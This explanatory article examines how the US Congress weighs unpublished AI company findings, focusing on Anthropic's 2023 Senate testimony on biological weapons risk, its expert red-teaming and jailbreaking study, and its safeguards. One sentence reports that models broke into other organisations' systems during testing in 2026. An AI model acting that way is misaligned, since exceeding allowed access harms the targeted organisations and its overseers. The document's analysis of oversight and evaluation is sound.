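# Unpublished AI company findings in testimony to the US Congress

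## How Congress takes and tests evidence from companies

Committees of the US Congress regularly invite artificial intelligence (AI) companies to testify about the capabilities and dangers of their systems. Sometimes a witness, under oath, reports an unpublished result from a test the company ran on its own model. No one else at the hearing can inspect the data or repeat the test, but legislators still have to decide how to respond.

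A non-public finding is a result that a company states while withholding the data, the method or both. The best-known example dates from 25 July 2023, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, told a Senate subcommittee that AI might fill the remaining gaps in bioweapons production within two to three years. Such a finding can still be checked if someone independent of the speaker has enough information or access to detect an error. A company can make this possible without publishing anything by showing the evidence to an outside laboratory, but no general rule of Congress requires it to.

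Part of the reason is that Congress built its methods of oversight mainly for the executive branch. The Legislative Reorganization Act of 1946 directed committees to study the "reports and data" that federal agencies submit, and later statutes have added to these submissions. The Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, writes in its handbook for members, the *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), that the lessons of overseeing agencies generally apply to private companies too. But an AI company has no standing duty to send a committee its test results, so what the committee learns depends on what it asks for and what the company volunteers.

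### Witnesses, statements and the oath

Davis (2007), in *House Committee Hearings*, a guide for House staff, explains that witnesses need an invitation to testify, and that committees consider carefully which viewpoints they want to hear and in what order. The chair, who belongs to the majority party, chooses most of the witnesses, though the minority has a limited right to call its own. A scientist who doubts a company's result therefore cannot testify against it without an invitation, and can at most send a letter, which the committee may or may not print.

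Company testimony usually exists in two versions, written and spoken. House rules call on witnesses to file a written statement beforehand and to keep their opening remarks to a brief summary of it. *House Committee Hearings* (Davis, 2010) describes questions from members as the usual next step. The written version is longer and is the natural place for a sample size or a description of method. Members react to the spoken version and reporters quote it, and its emphasis can differ a good deal from that of the written one. At the July 2023 hearing, printed as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Amodei told senators that his written testimony dealt with short-term, medium-term and long-term risks, and that his opening remarks would cover only the medium-term ones.

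Each member of a House committee gets five minutes to question each witness, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Hearings in the House of Representatives* (2006); the senators in July 2023 took seven-minute rounds. In that time a member can ask how many people took part in a study and press once if the answer is evasive, but can hardly work through a test protocol they have never seen.

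Some committees put company witnesses under oath and others do not. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the 2023 hearing, asked his three witnesses to stand and take an oath "in accordance with the custom of our Committee". Swearing in a witness makes a limited legal difference, because the broader of the two criminal statutes on lying to Congress applies with or without an oath.

### What the law can punish

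That statute is section 1001 of Title 18 of the US Code, the federal criminal code. A person breaks it by knowingly and willfully making a materially false statement in a matter within the jurisdiction of any branch of the federal government. The maximum sentence is usually five years in prison. As the Congressional Research Service explains in *False Statements and Perjury* (2024), a material statement need only be capable of influencing the body that hears it, and prosecutors need not show that it did. Corporations can commit the offence as well as individuals.

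The federal false statements law, 18 U.S.C. § 1001, covers only some statements to Congress. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Hubbard v. United States* (1995). Congress extended it to the legislative branch again in the *False Statements Accountability Act of 1996*, but only for administrative matters, such as claims for payment, and for "any investigation or review" that a committee conducts under its own authority and its chamber's rules. The Congressional Research Service takes this to include congressional hearings. A witness at a hearing on possible legislation, where the committee was not investigating anybody, could still argue that the hearing was neither an investigation nor a review.

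Silence is harder to punish than falsehood. Section 1001 also forbids concealing a material fact, but courts have held that this part applies only where some law already obliges the person to disclose it. An executive who describes a worrying test and leaves out that it had eight participants has, absent such a duty, concealed nothing in the legal sense. (Some states now require AI developers to disclose certain safety information.)

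The second statute, section 1621, covers perjury and requires the witness to be under oath. The witness must willfully state, as true, a material matter "which he does not believe to be true". Prosecutors must prove the falsehood with two independent witnesses, or with one witness and trustworthy corroboration. Under *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a literally true answer is not perjury, even if the witness meant it to mislead. Bronston, asked whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, replied that his company had once had one, which was true, but he had also had one himself. The Supreme Court threw out his conviction and left the remedy to "the questioner's acuity", meaning that the questioner should notice the evasion and ask again.

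So a company that invented a study and described it to a committee would be in real danger of prosecution, since investigators can establish whether a study took place. A company that ran a study and summarised it loosely would be in little danger, because a prosecutor would have to prove the summary false, and "Our tests produced concerning results" is compatible with almost any set of results. Forecasts are safer still, because a prediction about the next three years is neither true nor false when it is made, and the speaker can lie only about their own state of mind.

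In April 1994 the heads of the large American tobacco companies told a House committee that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Federal investigators later obtained thousands of pages of internal papers, including a memorandum in which the general counsel of one company, Brown & Williamson, described its business as "selling nicotine, an addictive drug". Jeffrey Wigand, the firm's former head of research, also testified that its chief executive had lied to Congress. Bergman and Zill reported in *The Criminal Case Against the Tobacco Industry*, for the television programme *Frontline*, that the Justice Department explored perjury charges but dropped them because it was difficult to prosecute anyone for a "belief". Prosecutors moved on to other theories, including conspiracy to defraud. When the department filed a civil suit against the cigarette companies in September 1999, it announced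 that its Criminal Division had no pending investigations of the industry. If that evidence could not support a charge over a statement about an existing product, a charge over an AI executive's sincere guess about a future model seems unlikely to succeed.

Prosecutions for lying to Congress are rare. A grand jury indicted James Comey, the former FBI director, in 2025. *False-Statement Case Puts Comey In Rare Company* (Bantz, 2025) places him on a relatively short list of officials charged over several decades. A judge dismissed the indictment that November because of how the prosecutor had been appointed. In 2026 prosecutors charged two former FBI agents with one count each (CBS News, *2 ex-FBI officials charged with lying to Congress about Hunter Biden laptop*). All three cases concern government officials, and none depends on a laboratory result.

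### The disclosure form

The House requires witnesses from outside government to submit disclosures in advance, under a rule meant to reveal who might be paying for their opinions. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Truth in Testimony Disclosure Form* requires them to list federal grants and contracts, and contracts or payments from foreign governments, that relate to the hearing's subject and that they or their organisation received in the previous 36 months. They must also name any organisation with an interest in that subject for which they act as a director, officer, adviser or other fiduciary, and attach a curriculum vitae. The committee posts the witness's statement and disclosures online, 24 hours before the appearance if practicable and no later than a day after it.

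Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, completed the form for a hearing of two House Homeland Security subcommittees on 17 December 2025. He testified there about a hacking campaign that Anthropic attributed to the Chinese state. On the form, he reported no federal grants or contracts on the subject and no foreign government money. He added, though the form did not appear to require it, that Anthropic had unpaid voluntary agreements with two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, for testing its models before release.

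Nothing on the form concerns evidence, such as the data behind a claim, how many cases the company examined, or whether anyone outside the company has seen them. Graham could fill in every line honestly, and the subcommittees would learn who pays Anthropic in connection with this subject and nothing about the evidence for its claims. The rule addresses the familiar worry about hired experts, but it does much less when the witness's employer is already known and holds the only copy of the data.

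### Getting more than the testimony

After a hearing, members can send the witness written questions, known as questions for the record. The printed record may include the answers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings*. This is the easiest way to get a number the witness did not give aloud, and a committee member can propose a question without majority support. But the process is slow. The government did not print the record of the July 2023 hearing until 2024. A company can also answer in generalities.

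Any member of Congress can write to a company. The letter is not legally binding, and its force comes from publicity and the company's wish to stay on good terms with the member. On 10 August 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing, nineteen House Democrats (Casar, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) wrote to the Speaker to request hearings at which the chief executives would answer questions under oath. They had to ask because members of the minority cannot convene a committee or compel a witness to attend.

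Of the tools described here, only a subpoena, a legal order to testify or produce documents, could force a company to hand over raw test results. A committee can always authorise one by majority vote. According to the Congressional Research Service's *A Survey of House and Senate Committee Rules on Subpoenas* (2026), most House committees also let the chair issue one without a vote, often after notifying or consulting the ranking member, the senior member of the minority. In the Senate, the chair usually needs the ranking member's agreement. At House Homeland Security, the committee that heard Graham, the chair must notify the ranking member and, where practicable, consult them at least 24 hours ahead, but does not need their consent. If the recipient refuses to comply, only the full House can authorise enforcement of a House committee's subpoena, so a chair who issues one quickly may still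 wait much longer for the company's files.

Some evidence would be dangerous to publish, such as a transcript in which a model gives useful advice on growing a pathogen, but a company can still show it to Congress in private. A committee can vote to close a hearing for national security reasons, and members or their staff can meet with a company without a vote. These sessions leave no public transcript, so outsiders cannot tell whether the private evidence matched the company's public statement.

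Congress also has its own investigators at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), its audit agency. Committees can direct work to the GAO, which puts requests from committee leaders ahead of those from individual members. The GAO has broad rights to federal agencies' records, but it can subpoena a private party's records only where a law or an agreement already gives it access. It could therefore more easily examine how a government institute tested a model than how Anthropic or OpenAI did.

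Congress also used to have the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972 to advise committees on technical questions. The office closed in 1995 after a new majority ended its funding, and the GAO has since taken on technology assessments. The old office would not have opened a company's files either, but its staff's main job was to explain technical evidence to members, including what was missing from it.

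### Red teaming, uplift and baseline

In company descriptions of tests for dangerous abilities, red teaming means having experts deliberately try to draw harmful behaviour or information out of a model. Amodei defined it for senators as "adversarial testing of AI systems to uncover bad behavior". The result depends on who the experts were, how long they had, and whether the model had its mitigations in place, meaning the training changes, filters and monitoring that a company adds to stop the model giving harmful help. Red teaming can establish that a model will produce a dangerous answer, but that alone doesn't show whether the answer helps anyone more than a search engine would.

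Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than without it. The baseline is the result without the model, usually from people who have only the internet. In an invented example, 20 of 100 volunteers with internet access write a workable laboratory plan, as do 30 of another 100 who also have the model. The uplift is ten percentage points, and the success rate with the model is 1.5 times the baseline. If the company had instead used a baseline of 100 people with no internet access, of whom 5 succeeded, the same 30 successes would be six times the baseline.

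The number of participants also matters. If 20 of 100 people succeed without the model and 30 of 100 succeed with it, a gap that large would appear by chance roughly one time in ten even if the model made no difference. With ten people in each group, 2 successes against 3 is a difference of one person. In either study, a witness could truthfully tell a committee that the model "raised success rates by half", and a member who did not know the baseline and the number of participants could not tell a strong result from noise.

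### Five questions for every case

The same questions suit a chief executive, a former employee with a grievance and a senator repeating what either of them said.

1. **What exactly did the speaker assert?** Testimony often runs together something the company observed, an interpretation of it and a forecast, and each needs different support.
2. **What was public that day?** A paper that appears eight months later may vindicate a witness, but it was no use to the members in the room.
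3. **What did the speaker withhold, and why?** Keeping back a pathogen recipe needs little defence. The reason rarely stretches to the number of participants or the choice of baseline.
4. **Who outside could check it?** This might be a government institute, an independent evaluator (an organisation outside the company that tests its models or reviews its internal evidence), or a rival with similar data. Someone who merely heard a briefing does not count unless they could have found the claim wrong.
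5. **What did legislators do with it?** They may have asked for the data, written the claim into a bill, or quoted it in a speech and left it there.

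## What Anthropic told the Senate about biological weapons in July 2023

Dario Amodei made his claim about biological weapons in five sentences of his opening remarks on 25 July 2023. He had also filed a longer written version, which differs in important ways. Both versions start from the premise that some steps in making a biological weapon require specialist knowledge that nobody can find on Google or in textbooks.

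He made three claims based on that premise. Anthropic had found that models at the time could fill in some of these steps. Extrapolating from recent progress, he saw a substantial risk that models could fill in all of them within two to three years. If they could, he said, many more people would be able to carry out a large-scale attack. Only the first claim is a test result. The second is a forecast, and the third is a judgement about what was stopping attackers at the time.

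### What current models could do

Amodei (2023) told senators in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* that Anthropic and its collaborators had studied whether AI systems could fill in some of the harder steps in producing biological weapons. The systems filled in some of these steps, "but incompletely and unreliably", and he called this an early sign of risk.

Amodei's finding was modest, and it is hard to check because he gave no success rate or number of steps and did not identify the model that the experts had tested. "Some" steps might mean two out of fifty or thirty out of fifty. An unreliable model could be right nine times in ten or once in a hundred, which would make a large difference to its usefulness to an attacker. A novice may also be unable to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

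In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, released on 8 August, he said that various people had misunderstood the work. He was not very worried about models reciting alarming facts about smallpox, because anyone could look them up. He was more concerned about knowledge that is scattered across many textbooks or that nobody has written down, such as how to tell what went wrong when a laboratory procedure fails. He said the models usually could not yet supply this knowledge, and even when they could, they sometimes made things up, which he described as "the thing that's keeping us safe". A senator who had heard only that the models "can fill in some of these steps" could easily have thought they were more capable than he described here.

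### Where "two to three years" came from

Amodei called his forecast "a straightforward extrapolation" from current systems. In his written testimony, he described the power of an AI system as roughly the number of chips used to train it, multiplied by their speed and by the effectiveness of the training algorithms. By his figures, the number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Together, these rates imply growth of roughly six- to twentyfold a year, or about thirtyfold to 8,000-fold over two to three years.

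The range is wide, but more importantly, he offered no way to estimate from this growth how many more steps models would fill in. To do that, a reader would need the scores of older and smaller models on the same questions, and some reason to think the missing steps were similar to those already filled in, rather than the hardest ones.

Anthropic had at least some data comparing current models with older ones. Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel on the podcast that the trend from earlier models to current ones pointed to "a real problem" in two or three years. When Patel suggested that a model might go from being right one time in 100 to one time in ten, Amodei agreed but did not give the real rates. He also likened the change to earlier cases of models picking up a skill, such as GPT-3 learning arithmetic. The analogy is a fair reason to expect models to gain the ability eventually, but it is a weaker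 guide to the year, because skills that models pick up abruptly do not follow a smooth trend.

His confidence also varied with the occasion. In his written statement and opening remarks he described a "substantial risk". Later in the hearing, answering Senator Blumenthal, he said the biological risks were "likely to come in 2 to 3 years". On the podcast he said he wouldn't put it at 100 per cent, and that "It could be 50-50." These statements don't directly contradict one another, but a legislator deciding how urgently to act would want to know whether he meant one chance in five or four in five.

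On 19 September, Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a set of commitments that tie safeguards to what its models can do. The company wrote that it was "unclear how much scale-up would be required" before a model presented a significant risk of catastrophe, though its results suggested a real risk that the next generation could reach that point. This is compatible with a substantial risk in two to three years, but harder to reconcile with the word "straightforward" in the July testimony.

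### From missing knowledge to more attackers

The claim about attackers depends on the need for specialist knowledge being their main obstacle. In his spoken remarks Amodei called it "one of the things that currently keeps us safe", and he did not argue in either version that it was the most important. A group that knew every step would still need materials, equipment, time and practical skill, and would have to avoid detection.

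Some specialists thought that he and others were underrating these obstacles. Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023) includes an interview with Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a professor at George Mason University who has interviewed former scientists from the American and Soviet biological weapons programmes. She said that people tend to assume new technologies will develop linearly and overlook the difficulties their users face. Her research suggested that each stage needs its own highly trained experts. She argued that an AI model might one day replace some of their work but could not reproduce what people learn by working in a laboratory.

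The anonymous blogger 1a3orn made a related point in *Propaganda or Science* (2023), a review of the evidence behind one policy paper on open-source AI. 1a3orn argued that anyone who wants to restrict models on these grounds should show that lacking the information a model supplies is a significant obstacle to making a weapon. If knowledge is a tiny part of the difficulty, a model that supplies all of it leaves most of the difficulty in place.

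Amodei had a partial answer, because the missing pieces he described on the podcast are close to what Ben Ouagrham-Gormley calls tacit knowledge, and his example, working out why a procedure failed, is something a person can at least partly put into words. Finding out how far written advice can replace laboratory experience requires watching people attempt laboratory work with and without a model, and Anthropic had reported no such trial to the Senate.

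### What changed between the page and the microphone

Amodei's opening remarks were a shortened version of his written statement, and some of the qualifications went missing on the way.

| | Written statement | Opening remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Current models | First signs of "risk" | First signs of "danger" |
| Forecast | Substantial risk in two to three years, "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place" | Substantial risk in two to three years |
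| Result | More actors with the technical capability for a large-scale attack | Many more actors able "to carry out" such attacks |
| People briefed | US officials and private research institutes | US officials |
| Offer to senators | A more detailed private briefing | None |

The most important omission is the condition that the developer leaves the model unprotected. With that condition, the forecast is about what a model could do rather than what will happen. The conditional forecast could be true even if safeguards keep every would-be attacker from getting useful help. It is also much harder to disprove, because if nothing bad happens by 2026, the speaker can credit the safeguards.

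Amodei came close to stating the condition elsewhere in the hearing. A sentence or two after the forecast, he said that Anthropic had put mitigations into its own deployed models and that private action would not be enough. Near the end, he warned of "a really bad time" without restraints on what people can do with AI systems. Someone who heard the full two and a quarter hours could have inferred the condition, but most people encountered the claim in a sentence or two. The Washington Times (2023), for example, briefly reported his warning that AI might fill in all the missing pieces in two to three years.

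His most specific dates also came near the end. Senator Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, had asked each witness for one or two recommendations. Amodei asked for a regime of testing and auditing, and said it had to come fast: "I would really target 2025, 2026, maybe even some chance of 2024." It is unclear from the record printed by the Senate Judiciary Committee whether he expected the danger in those years or wanted tests in place by then. He may have meant both, since the tests would be of little use if they came after the danger. The years 2025 and 2026 are two to three years after July 2023, but the end of 2024 was only seventeen months away. His written statement does not mention 2024, and he gave no reason for adding it.

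### What the senators had in place of data

The written statement describes its account of the findings as "very coarse". The senators received assurances about how Anthropic had reached the findings and who had been worried by them, but not the results themselves.

The study took six months, which is little indication of how much work the experts did. Amodei called the experts "world-class" in both versions of his testimony but named none of them. When Blumenthal asked whether the law should require testers to have certain qualifications, Amodei replied that in biology the key had been to use "world experts" and to concentrate on a few things. The experts' standing makes the finding about current models more credible, because a good biologist can tell whether an answer about biology is right. It adds much less credibility to the forecast, which is mainly a claim about how fast AI will improve.

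Amodei also told the subcommittee that Anthropic had briefed a number of officials, "all of whom found the results disquieting". He did not name them, and nothing he said suggests that they had tested the model or seen the scores.

The only outside authority Amodei named, and only in writing, was Jason Matheny, president of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that does a great deal of work for the US government. In *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, Matheny (2023) had told a different Senate committee in March 2023 that AI might help design pathogens more destructive than those found in nature, and he recommended spending more on biodefence. He reported no tests of language models. His concern was the invention of new pathogens, whereas Anthropic had studied whether a model could supply know-how that a would-be attacker lacks. Amodei accurately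 wrote that Matheny had mentioned "some similar concerns", but the citation shows only that another expert was worried and adds no further results.

The remaining item, a private briefing he offered to any interested senator, was the only one on the list that could have led a member to the evidence. How much a senator learned would have depended on whether Anthropic showed the questions and scores or a longer summary of its conclusions.

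### What the company published the next day

Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), a post on the company's website dated 26 July, contains more about the study than either version of the testimony. Anthropic had spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts, who learned to converse with the model and "jailbreak" it (get round its trained refusals), and assessed what it could tell them about acquiring and designing biological weapons. At forty hours a week, 150 hours is a little under four weeks of work for one person, though Anthropic's own staff presumably put in more time. This is a respectable effort for a first look at a new question, but senators who heard of a six-month "intensive study" may have imagined a much larger one.

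The experts used a special interface without the monitoring and enforcement tools that Anthropic ran on its public product. This was a sensible way to find out what the model could do, but it means the results do not describe what an ordinary customer could have got from Claude that summer.

According to the post, this kind of work begins by settling what information is dangerous, how pieces of it combine to cause harm, and how accurate and frequent the answers would have to be. One alarming answer is rarely enough, because an attacker usually has to combine many correct pieces. Suppose, for illustration, that a task has ten steps, the model gets each one right half the time, and the user cannot spot mistakes. The chance of getting all ten right is about one in a thousand. If the model improves to nine times in ten, the chance rises to about one in three. A model can therefore look almost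 harmless and become much more useful after an improvement that seems moderate on any single question. This is a good reason to take early, unreliable successes seriously, and it makes accuracy per step the most important number in the study.

Anthropic did not publish that number. It wrote that it had developed "quantitative evaluations" but did not give the scores, the number of questions or how it graded the answers. It reported that current models could produce expert-level knowledge, infrequently in most of the areas it had studied and more often in others. It had found "indications" that larger models were more capable, but did not say how many sizes it had compared or how big the difference was. It also expected that access to tools could make models more capable in biology.

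The company then concluded that a model without mitigations could speed up someone trying to misuse biology, compared with having only the internet, and could let them do things they otherwise could not. It wrote that both effects "are likely small today, but growing relatively fast". Neither version of Amodei's testimony had included the word "small" or an equivalent, though his talk of nascent signs suggested the same thing.

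Later in the same post, under future research, Anthropic described measuring how much a model speeds up someone trying to cause harm, compared with a tool such as a search engine, as "a very important experiment". The company had therefore published opinions about uplift and how fast it was growing while describing the measurement of uplift as future work. Those opinions probably had some basis, because Anthropic had the judgement of several experts who knew the scientific literature, and such experts can often recognise an answer that would be hard to find online. But the post gives no sign that anyone had timed two groups at a task. Anthropic later ran a small comparison of novices with and without a model, which it described in *Strategic warning for AI risk*.

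In *Propaganda or Science*, the blogger 1a3orn wrote that Anthropic's post left open what "small" meant, how confident the company was in its forecast, whether the experts had also spent 150 hours looking for the same information on the internet, and how a bad actor with textbooks and journal subscriptions would compare. 1a3orn granted that Anthropic's statements were more than zero evidence, but thought them too weak to base policy on.

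By September the company was more explicit about the models it had then. In its scaling policy, it estimated that Claude 2, launched that July, mostly gave information that raised the danger no more than a search engine would. Claude 2 sometimes gave information that raised it further, but too unreliably to pose a significant risk yet. In a short summary, Anthropic described the information that models at this level can give as "not yet useful". This is consistent with what Amodei told the Senate, but much less alarming than what most people took from the hearing.

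### The reason for secrecy, and the safeguards

Anthropic said it withheld the details because they were "highly sensitive", which is clearly true of the experts' questions and the correct answers. It added that, for the same reason, this sort of testing needs trusted partners and strong information security.

In the comments on *Propaganda or Science*, an employee of SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, defended researchers who withhold evidence, writing that many people in the field have evidence they think would be dangerous to share and that their views make more sense once critics allow for this. The employee also acknowledged that someone who has misread a secret example is still wrong, and that outsiders cannot correct them. 1a3orn replied that an organisation seeking laws on the basis of secret information should make the reasoning it can show very clear, and should invite trusted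 people who disagree to work on the question, and pay them.

Anthropic seems to have accepted part of this. In the post, it called for new, impartial third parties to run national security evaluations, which implies that suitable ones did not yet exist. In the meantime, it was piloting a process for AI developers to report such risks to one another. At the hearing, Amodei described the process as "less about reporting to the public" than about alerting other companies.

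Anthropic also described three safeguards. It had changed how it trained its models so that they were less likely to respond to harmful requests about biology, using "constitutional AI", a method in which a model learns to judge answers against a written set of principles. It had added classifiers, programs that screen for harmful content, to make it harder for someone to collect a whole chain of expert-level answers. It had also built systems to identify and cut off users who broke its rules. The company wrote that the training changes "meaningfully reduce harmful outputs", but again gave no figure. It did not report whether the experts who had learned to jailbreak the model had tried again with the safeguards in place.

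The written forecast depended on mitigations, so readers had to trust two unpublished results, one that the danger was coming and the other that known safeguards could substantially reduce it. Even if both were right, Anthropic's safeguards covered only Anthropic's models. Amodei wrote that bad actors might build their own AI, steal a company's model, or adapt an open model if a powerful enough one became available.

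### Gryphon Scientific

Anthropic did not name its experts in the testimony or the post. In November 2023 Semafor reported that the company had hired Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity research firm, for the 150 hours of red teaming. Anthropic declined to comment further on the findings. Gryphon's head, Rocco Casagrande, spoke in general terms, telling Semafor that the models were much better at science than he had expected. Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, has also briefed White House officials on the subject, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024).

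*Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (Casagrande, 2023), sent to Senator Chuck Schumer on 6 December 2023 for one of his forums on AI, gives the fullest account of the work. Anthropic had approached Gryphon, which had been working with AI developers since February. Gryphon's staff wrote several dozen questions about gaps in knowledge at every stage of developing a biological weapon. They put each question to the models at least ten times, because a language model can answer differently each time. The models often made mistakes or invented things, but they answered almost every question correctly at least sometimes, and some critical ones nearly always.

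Gryphon also tested versions that simulated the models as they had been several months or a year earlier. It asked more than a dozen questions 10,000 times and found the earlier versions significantly worse. This is the best public support for Amodei's extrapolation because it compares versions over time on a fixed set of questions. However, it covers about a year, and Casagrande published no scores either. He concluded that a study a year earlier would probably have found the risk low, and that by the following year models that could truly help with misuse "might already be available". That is closer to Amodei's "some chance of 2024" than to his estimate of two to three years.

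Casagrande saw the models at first hand and knew the biology, but AI companies were paying his firm. His statement refers to language models in general and mentions several developers, so it is not always clear which results come from Claude. It counts in his favour that he volunteered the main limitation of the work, even though he was "surprised and dismayed" by what the models could do. He wrote that the red-team study alone could not show whether the knowledge would be enough to enable an attacker, or whether a language model was a better source of it than a search engine or a library. He called the lack of a sufficiently large comparison "a major shortcoming" of Gryphon's work so far.

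## How senators used a claim they had not examined

According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's printed record, five senators attended the hearing on 25 July 2023 at which Amodei testified about the study: the Democrats Richard Blumenthal, Amy Klobuchar and Jon Ossoff, and the Republicans Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn. They could question him about the study as soon as he had described it, but none asked for Anthropic's data, and only Blumenthal raised biology.

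The focus on biological attack came from Amodei and the chairman, though readers of The Star's *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023), published the next day, may have got a different impression. Senators of both parties were alarmed about AI, but Klobuchar asked mainly about elections and scams, and Blackburn about privacy and musicians' livelihoods. *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from Sen. Josh Hawley's office, describes his questions as being about Big Tech's role in smaller AI firms, supply chains and offshored jobs.

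### The chairman's opening

Blumenthal had read the written statements before the hearing. He told the witnesses that people in Connecticut kept calling AI "scary", and that the testimony reinforced their nightmares. He meant this as a compliment, and said the witnesses had provided "objective, fact-based views on what the dangers are".

Blumenthal then said that "a number of you have put the timeline at 2 years" for some of the most severe biological dangers. He said it might be shorter, given the quantity and speed of chips and the effectiveness of algorithms, the three factors in Amodei's written forecast. But Amodei had written that there was a substantial risk within two to three years if nobody put safeguards in place. Blumenthal used only the lower figure and left out the condition about safeguards. He also attributed the forecast to several witnesses, although only Amodei put a date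 on biological danger in the spoken testimony. Amodei's opening remarks left out the condition too, but they cannot explain Blumenthal's version, because Blumenthal spoke first and was working from the longer written text.

In the second round of questions, Blumenthal went further, saying that all three witnesses seemed to agree that superhuman AI was "perhaps just a couple of years away" and had described it in terms of viruses, pandemics and toxic chemicals. This merged two forecasts, which Amodei separated again. He said the biological risks were likely in two to three years, and the risks from truly autonomous models would come later, though perhaps not much later. Yoshua Bengio, the deep learning pioneer, said the timing was very uncertain and could be a few years or "a couple of decades", because nobody can predict research. Blumenthal thanked him and turned to the third witness, Stuart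 Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley.

Blumenthal did have an argument for taking forecasts seriously. Russell had recalled in his written testimony that the physicist Lord Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933, and Blumenthal concluded that people who set limits on human ingenuity are repeatedly proved wrong. That is a good reason not to dismiss a warning, but it doesn't help determine whether the danger is two years away or twenty, and a senator could find just as many examples of technologies that arrived late or never.

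### What Bengio and Russell could corroborate

The other two witnesses could speak with authority on one part of Amodei's forecast, the speed of AI progress. Bengio told the subcommittee that he and many other leading researchers had revised their estimates of when AI would reach human-level intelligence, from decades or even centuries to "a few years or decades". The revision supports the view that progress was fast, but the new range is far too wide to confirm a date.

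Russell and Bengio could not corroborate the finding about biology. In his written testimony (*Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, 2023), Russell called himself "primarily an AI researcher" and said his subject was how people can keep control of systems more powerful than themselves. Neither he nor Bengio claimed at the hearing to have seen Anthropic's results, and no senator asked either man what he thought of them. Both mentioned biological weapons, but only as an example. Russell wanted regulators to recall systems for offences ranging from defaming people to helping terrorists build such weapons. Bengio warned that bad actors will need less expertise as open models improve.

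Bengio also said that work on countermeasures would have to bring AI researchers together with specialists in national security and in biological and chemical weapons. None of the witnesses was such a specialist. An exchange about China suggests that having one might have made a difference. When Blumenthal asked which countries were closest to the United States in AI, Russell, who had been in China a month earlier talking to its main AI institutions, replied that "we've slightly overstated the level of threat" they currently presented, explaining that they had mostly been building inferior copies of American systems. A witness with first-hand knowledge of weapons biology might have qualified Amodei's claim in the same way, or strengthened it.

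### What Hawley tested

Hawley first asked how much of Anthropic Google owned. Amodei guessed a percentage in the "low double digits" and said he would need to follow up. Hawley cited press reports that Google had paid $300 million for at least 10 per cent, and Amodei agreed that the figures sounded broadly correct. Hawley then asked why the companies had not publicised the deal when they made it, and whether Google planned to build Claude into its search engine. Amodei said he could not speak for Google, and that the relationship was mainly about computing hardware.

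These were proper questions about a witness's interests. But Hawley was worried that Google would use Claude to hold people's attention and sell them things, which has no bearing on whether Claude could help make a weapon. He didn't ask whether Anthropic stood to gain from the rules Amodei was requesting.

In the second round, Hawley turned to national security and asked what a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would do to AI production. Amodei used the forecast in his reply, though it rested on an unpublished result about biology. He said that "some of these very scary applications" were two to three years away, while new chip factories in the United States might take five to seven, so the country had to build them faster. Hawley said "Yes. Good." and went on to the treatment of workers in Kenya who had screened violent material for OpenAI.

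Hawley pressed hardest on subjects that journalists had already covered. His questions about Google drew on press reports, including one in the Financial Times, and his questions about Kenya drew on that day's Wall Street Journal. When Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, testified to the same subcommittee in September, Hawley challenged him with a New York Times account of the company's chatbot urging a reporter to leave his wife. Anthropic did not publish its account of the biology study until the day after the July hearing, so anyone preparing questions had little to work from beyond what Amodei had written about it.

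### Arguments for openness, applied elsewhere

Members and witnesses made a good case for independent checking, but they were discussing other subjects. Klobuchar, who was supporting a bill to make social media companies share data with researchers, asked Russell why such access mattered. He described negotiating for three years with a large platform, which then withdrew. He said an official at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development had told him he was about the tenth person to report the same experience. Bengio added that many academics have no commercial ties and have a reputation to protect, which makes them a good yardstick. Amodei agreed that transparency was important "even as a broader issue", and gave the example of research into how AI systems reach decisions.

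Earlier, in an answer about election disinformation, Russell had pointed out that stock markets would collapse if companies could make up their quarterly figures, which is why outside accountants audit those figures. The same reasoning applies to a company's account of its own safety tests, but nobody at the hearing made that point.

### The question about testers

Near the end, Blumenthal asked the only question that touched on Anthropic's method. Recalling the written testimony and a private conversation with Amodei, he said Anthropic had worked with world-class biosecurity experts over many months to identify the risks that Claude 2 might pose. Amodei had mentioned the launch of Claude 2 in his opening remarks but had not said which model the biology study examined, so Blumenthal either learned in private that it was Claude 2 or assumed so. He thought Amodei had also mentioned another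 company that "basically used graduate students to do the same task". He saw an enormous difference between the two approaches and asked whether the law should set qualifications for testers.

Amodei favoured a high level of expertise but declined to criticise other companies. He said that a company could design a test it thought reliable and find out later that it was not, "even if you had all the good intent in the world", so he wanted rules that could change as people learned more. This candid answer applied equally to his own study. Blumenthal did not ask the natural follow-up question of how Anthropic knew that its test was reliable. Instead, he took up Amodei's comparison with early aircraft and talked about military planes.

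Blumenthal also oversimplified the contrast between experts and students. Experts are better at drawing dangerous material out of a model and judging whether it is correct. But measuring uplift requires participants who lack that expertise, because the fear is that a model will help such people. Graduate students with some biology might be suitable. Nobody gave the details needed to tell whether the unnamed company had run a poor red-teaming exercise or a reasonable uplift study.

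### Incident reports and written questions

Blumenthal, a former state attorney general, brought up the duty of airlines and manufacturers to report accidents. He said AI companies had no such duty, so a company that discovered an alarming incident could leave it "entirely undisclosed". He asked the witnesses whether they favoured a reporting requirement, and all three nodded.

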